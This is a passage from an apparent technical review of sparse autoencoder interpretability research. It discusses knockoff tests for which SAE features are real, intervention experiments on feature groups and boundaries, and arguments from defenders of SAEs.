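The methods above compare networks or dictionaries. Knockoffs, the artificial copies described earlier, instead test which features of one SAE help to predict a label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies them to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and aims for at most 10% false discoveries. The method works as follows:

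1. Create a knockoff copy of each feature.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all 512 features and all 512 copies.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the feature's own weight. Call the result W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t)/(the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

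A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large losses estimates how many of the large wins are due to chance. The study kept 129 features, so at most 11 can have lost by a margin as large as the threshold, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth loss would raise the ratio above 10%.

The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. The study drew them from a Gaussian, while SAE activations have many exact zeros and no negative values, so the 10% limit holds only approximately. A feature can also be informative and still fail the test, so the study's conclusion that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow.

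Groups of similar features are especially likely to fail. If two features are identical, neither adds information beyond the other, so the method has no basis for keeping either. Near-duplicates are also a problem. When two features have a correlation of 0.98, the study's construction produces copies that correlate at 0.96 or more with their originals, so an original can hardly outperform its copy. Each feature in a tight cluster could therefore fail even if the cluster as a whole predicts the label very well.

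Testing groups would require copying each group as a unit and comparing its combined weight with its copy's. For future work, the study suggests selecting groups first and then features within them. A positive result still wouldn't show that a gap separates the group from others, or that the network had learned it. An SAE for a random network could have single-word features for "superb" and "awful", which would also predict the label.

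### Moving activations within and between groups

Interventions can show whether the network itself uses a group as a unit. The simplest is to remove features and measure the damage. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing randomly chosen stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, passing the SAE's reconstruction back to GPT-2 each time. Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Yet removing the unstable set harmed the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

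A similar experiment could compare a cluster with random sets of features that have the same size, firing rate and strength. If removing a supposed weather cluster hurts predictions about weather much more than removing random sets does, the cluster matters for weather. But removing a random selection of features from several weather clusters might do just as much damage, so the researcher would need to test that too before concluding that the cluster's boundaries matter.

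A direct test of a boundary requires steps of equal size within and between groups. Suppose an SAE switches from one temperature feature to another at 70 degrees. A researcher could move activations from the average for 62 degrees to the average for 67, then to 72 and 77, making every step equally long. Steering along any continuous path changes the output smoothly, so the useful measurement is how much each step changes the network's later activations.

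If the three steps change them by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 units, the boundary at 70 degrees has no special role in the network. Changes of 0.2, 2.5 and 0.2 units would suggest that the network responds differently to temperatures on either side of the boundary. Repeating the test around other temperatures would show whether the jump occurs only at the SAE's boundary. The probability of a single word such as "hot" would be a poor measure, because people's use of the word has its own boundary.

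If the groups are separate, a path between them crosses a region that real activations never occupy, where the network's behaviour may be arbitrary. Moving activations to those of real inputs on either side avoids most of this problem. The choice of direction also matters. The causal editing test trains a mask to select which features to swap, and the soft-frozen dictionary did as well as a trained one. Successful editing with selected features is therefore weak evidence that those features form a natural group. Directions calculated from the inputs, such as the difference between two group averages, don't depend on this selection.

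### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results without giving up the method. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their data also provide an argument for trained dictionaries. With five features instead of one, the fully trained SAE's lead over the best frozen baseline grew from 0.03 to 0.05, and the baseline made about a third more errors than the trained SAE did. Korznikov and colleagues consider this gap small and count it against the idea that SAEs learn concepts collectively. But the five-feature test is the closest they come to testing a group, and training helped more there than with a single feature.

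Peng and colleagues give a broader defence in their theory of atomic features. They argue that SAEs differ because each recovers only the most common features in its training data. If so, a larger SAE should keep those features and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The unstable features in GPT-2 fired less often, which fits this account, but Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared features that fired often.

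The theory includes a proof that replacing a dictionary of features with a smaller one can make descriptions less sparse. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and the data contain enough variety for every combination of K features. Any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly must then use at least 2K features for some inputs. For example, a person who usually sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for both, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. Sparsity favours separate words as long as trees and pavements also occur separately.

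The proof doesn't cover the continuous concepts for which spurious groups are most likely. It requires any 2K features in the dictionary to be linearly independent, where K is the number of features active at a time. If an SAE describes a circle with two active features at a time, any four features would have to be independent, which is impossible in a plane. The SAE can rotate its features around the circle and describe it equally well.

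The best evidence for this defence comes from comparing SAEs trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of SAEs. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%. This is a stricter test than changing the seed, because a feature that reflects a quirk of one collection shouldn't appear in another. But common words occur in most collections, and an SAE can find single-word features even in a random network. Repeating the comparison on embedding models with random weights would show how much of the agreement depends on what the models learned.
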